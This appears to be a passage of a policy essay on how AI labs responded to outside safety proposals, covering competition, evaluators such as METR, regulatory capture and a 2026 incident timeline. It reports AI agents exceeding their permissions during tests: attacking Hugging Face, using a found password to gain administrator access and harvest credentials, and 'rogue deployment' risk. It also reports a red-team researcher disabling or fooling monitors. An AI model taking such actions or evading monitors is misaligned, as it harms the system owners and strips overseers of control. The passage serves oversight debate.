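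| A promise to pause if all rivals do (2025) | Hunger strikers | Consequence | None known at the time | Anthropic has reportedly pledged to slow down on that condition |
| A halt when safeguards fall behind (2023) | ARC Evals, now METR | Trigger, consequence and exit | Rivals would carry on, and evidence of danger is rarely clear | Anthropic promises a delay mainly while it has a significant lead |
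| Tripwires fixed in advance (2024) | Karnofsky, before he joined Anthropic | Trigger | Early thresholds were badly placed | Labs interpret most of their own thresholds |
| A numerical limit on risk (2024–25) | GovAI and SaferAI | Declined | The science is immature | No lab is known to have one |
| Evaluators with deep access and freedom to publish (2024–26) | METR and Apollo Research | Judge, at OpenAI | Confidentiality, and a lack of agreed standards | METR works inside Anthropic, and four groups have narrower terms at OpenAI |
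| Outside control over releases (2026) | Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, among others | Declined | None known | No lab has granted it, but Amodei wants a government to have it |
| A cap on computing power (2024–25) | Aguirre, ControlAI and MIRI | Declined | Amodei prefers limits on capability | Laws use compute only to decide which models they cover |
| Safety duties that California could enforce (2024) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups | Judge and consequence | Rules should be federal, or standards weren't ready | Newsom vetoed the bill, and milder state laws followed |
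| A ban on superintelligence (2025) | Future of Life Institute | Declined | Rival states, and the benefits of AI | OpenAI proposes limits that can rise |
| A third of research budgets for safety (2023) | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Declined | None known | No lab has publicly adopted it |
| A safe harbour for testers (2024) | Longpre and colleagues | Judge | None known | Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to judge good faith, and no change is known |
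| Freedom for staff to warn the public (2024) | Thirteen current and former lab employees | Judge and consequence | Confidentiality | OpenAI dropped its exit terms, and California protects some staff |

The labs declined six of these thirteen requests and weakened the other seven. In these cases, no lab gave an outsider the power to stop its work.

### Competition and money

The simplest explanation is that no small group can offer a lab anything worth as much as its competitive position. Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan site hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, a record for a share listing. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, put its value at roughly $1.5 trillion.

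The labs have also been losing money. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026. Companies losing this much need investors to believe that the next model will arrive on time. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

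This explains the refusals to pause or to cap computing power. It is harder to reconcile with 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work for weeks. They were prepared to lose time as long as they decided when to stop and restart. A legal safe harbour for testers would have burdened them very little, but Meta and Anthropic still kept the right to decide who deserved it.

One explanation is that control is worth money. A lab can plan around a six-week delay of its own, but it can't plan around an outside body that might approve a model in a day or hold it for a year. Investors would presumably value a company less if it were exposed to that uncertainty. This seems to explain why labs would refuse an outside veto, but it seems like a stretch for whistleblowing policies, which most of the labs that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2025 hadn't published in full.

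David Sacks disputes the claim that the leading labs can't slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post of 13 September, in which he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and told them to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. If he was right, even these two labs, which had the strongest case for not stopping alone, had no valid reason to keep going.

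He probably overstated their lead. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. A Chinese model was also close behind OpenAI's on another index.

### What the outside groups have to work with

METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leadership and policy staff. Anthropic was moving more people than that into safety and security work in one autumn. METR raised $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit, but Anthropic's share sale raised more than 1,100 times as much.

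The six METR employees at Anthropic make up about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Sending six people to each of the five frontier labs would take 30, more than the whole list.

Money may no longer be the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which is nearly twice what the same funder gave Epoch AI from March 2025 to July 2026. Trained people and access to the labs are harder to get than donations, and the labs control that access.

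METR refuses money from frontier labs and donations that their employees make or direct. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so a lab that hosts its work can also be its customer.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it needs each lab's models and documents to evaluate that lab, which is a kind of operational dependence.

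SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

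The point about authority is the strongest of these. In the spring, METR's ties didn't stop it from publishing its disagreement with Anthropic's case on automated research, but they could still influence which questions it asks and how hard it pushes.

In November METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. By that estimate, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company had said in October that it couldn't publish some information about compute and training, which presumably makes up most of the evidence about research speed.

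So METR could publish an alarming conclusion, which evaluators in 2023 had no right to do, but readers had to take much of it on trust. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to see what a company does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do all three with medical devices, since it reviews them before sale and can recall them. METR can see a good deal of what Anthropic does and has some power to require justification, but it has no power to impose consequences.

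### Influence that takes years

People who are more hopeful about small outside groups argue that these groups gain influence late. A group works out an idea, and a lab ignores or weakens it. When something frightening happens later, lab leaders need a plan, and the group has already written one.

Amodei's five principles for legislation are the best evidence for this. The table follows their wording in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and matches each principle to the earliest similar request from outside the labs.

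| Amodei's principle, November 2026 | Earliest similar outside proposal | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before release, and when a lab starts training or using a frontier model internally | SB 1047, whose early version required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it (early 2024) | Almost three years |
| Compulsory tests and audits, with a government power to block | Outside audits of shared safety protocols, in the pause letter (March 2023); the letter had no blocking power | Three years and eight months |
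| Embedded evaluators | METR's request for formal arrangements and access commitments (2024) | Two to three years |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Karnofsky's tripwire for models that automate AI research (2024); it had no fixed wait | About two years |
| No training or deployment above set capability levels without matching safeguards | ARC Evals' if-then commitments (2023) | More than three years |

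The lags measure how long Amodei took to ask for a law, and no such law exists yet. They don't show that he took the ideas from these groups. In September, Amodei linked to his July 2023 US Senate testimony as proof that Anthropic had long advocated regulation, so he may have held some of these views for years before he thought binding limits were worth proposing.

The rule in the last row is the most awkward for Anthropic, which adopted a voluntary version in 2023 and withdrew its core promise in February 2026, nine months before Amodei asked Congress to impose something similar on everyone. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. That is a good argument for a law, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its own promise supports it.

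### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had also accessed other organisations' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. The order of events around these incidents matters for judging what they caused.

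- **May:** METR publishes its first Frontier Risk Report. It concludes that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which means agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR expects sturdier ones to become much more plausible within months.
- **10 June:** Amodei asks for compulsory testing and a government power to block releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.
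- **July:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Lab employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*. Late in the month, the UK's AI Security Institute logs 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training.
- **8 to 12 September:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules, and Amodei calls for slower progress.
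- **15 October:** METR's team starts work inside Anthropic.
- **30 November:** Amodei publishes the five principles.

The incidents can't have caused the request for a government veto, which came a month earlier. Embedded evaluation had also begun. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic in the spring, acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

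After July, Amodei's requests covered training and internal use as well as releases. This makes sense, because the agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a lab's own test, and a rule about releases would not have stopped them. The first long halts also came after the attack, which led to one within weeks. METR's warning in May had led to no announced halt.

Besides the attack, Amodei's other reason was the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and voters were about to elect a new Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes legislation more likely. A lab that expects legislation has a good reason to publish its own draft first.

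After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental record more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The code then had no real penalty for a member that did nothing. The White House Accord of September 2026 at least provides for an external auditor, but it has no legal penalties either.

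Campaigners and legislators made stronger requests after the summer. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence within days of Coxon's resignation. According to headlines in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, by the end of November a lawsuit also sought to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI, and developers had called for a stop to publishing the newest models. Some of this escalation would probably have happened anyway, since the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence and MIRI's draft treaty both date from 2025.

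The evaluators didn't escalate in the same way. In October METR had its strongest argument yet for a power to delay a model, but its public proposal asked only for better access and more freedom to publish.

### Proposals the labs had good reason to refuse

Some requests were flawed, and a careful lab might have declined them even if it had no competitors. The 2023 letter had no usable trigger, a numerical limit on risk needs estimates that nobody can yet make reliably, and a private veto holder would not be accountable to voters.

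If a lab really declined or weakened a proposal because of a flaw, it should have accepted the parts it had no objection to or offered a repaired version, and changed its mind once the flaw was gone. Anthropic did some of this. It sent California's legislators replacement terms for SB 1047, and Amodei asked for slower progress once he thought the extra time would be useful.

In other cases nobody suggested a fix. Pichai didn't ask for the government moratorium that would have met his objection to the pause. The labs that removed numbers from their thresholds rarely replaced them with better ones, and no lab offered to let an independent reviewer judge good faith under a safe harbour.

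The 2023 letter also left out details that the labs were better placed to supply. OpenAI knew how much compute GPT-4 had used and could have suggested a figure for "more powerful than GPT-4". These omissions explain why no lab could sign the letter as written, but not why none of them proposed an edit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks and other critics explain this less charitably, saying that labs support whatever rules help them and call it safety. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his version to May 2025, when he said Anthropic was exaggerating legitimate concerns. That October he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

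The most serious argument is about costs. An audit costs roughly the same for any company, so it burdens small companies most. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Wilcox adds that Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from rules that cast suspicion on free, downloadable ones.

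How much an audit requirement protects the big labs depends on the threshold the law sets. At SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, a $1 million audit would have added about 1% to the cost of computing power. If compute costs scale in proportion, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, and the same audit adds 10%. The audit would be a much larger share of costs for anyone who cheaply adapts an existing model of that size. So Sacks's objection matters at the low threshold he criticised, but a higher threshold would largely meet it.

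He also predicted that approval would take years, as it does at the FDA. Rost reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI by early 2025, so an approval regime can approve many products. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI.

Critics also point to money. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support. The donation rule on METR's website covers lab employees but doesn't mention investors, which is a real gap. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose letter asked Anthropic to stop along with everyone else, so his donations don't consistently serve the company's interests.

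The same article criticised Amodei's essay in September for ignoring product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In November Amodei wrote that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to set stricter ones. Mowshowitz, who often criticises him, strongly agreed with both points. A company trying to shield itself would have asked for the opposite, as the industry draft that Anthropic had supported in October partly did by overriding certain state laws.

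Sacks's own test was whether the labs would slow down without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI partly passed it. Anthropic delayed its next model, but it had already released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

Sacks has been less clear about how far he wants them to slow down. On the Monday after his post, he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He may have meant that two companies could safely slow down but the whole country could not.

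Amodei has a friendlier version of the same explanation. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. On this view, labs adopt what suits them, and outsiders can influence them by changing what that is. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to look like a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters.

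This explanation fits the exit agreements that OpenAI dropped after bad publicity, and the safety frameworks, which cost little and reassure customers. It is hard to disprove, because you can find a benefit in anything a lab adopts after the event. OpenAI's open-ended September halt is the hardest case for it, but Sacks would say the company was protecting itself from lawsuits and giving customers the reliable product they wanted.

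### What nobody can infer from these cases

No one can observe how the same labs would have acted without outside pressure. Comparing them with labs that faced less pressure would be informative if the labs were otherwise alike. Zhipu and Minimax, two Chinese companies, signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework, but they also work under different laws and sell to different customers.

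The table at the start contains only requests that became public. Suppose outsiders made 20 requests in public and 20 in private, and the labs accepted two of the public ones. If the labs also accepted ten of the private ones, the outsiders succeeded 30% of the time. If they accepted none, the outsiders succeeded 5% of the time. The public evidence would be the same in both cases.

People also move between labs and outside groups. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while Karnofsky moved from outside into a lab. When a lab adopts an idea that circulated in this small community, even the people involved may not know whether it came from outside.

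The four explanations also predict many of the same outcomes. A lab that feared its rivals would refuse a six-month pause, and so would a lab that thought the letter was badly drafted or one that only adopts rules that help it. Requests that would not delay a lab's work distinguish the explanations better, but there are few of them. The evidence on the effect of a shock comes mostly from one summer, when the attack on Hugging Face coincided with faster AI research, a share sale and an election campaign.
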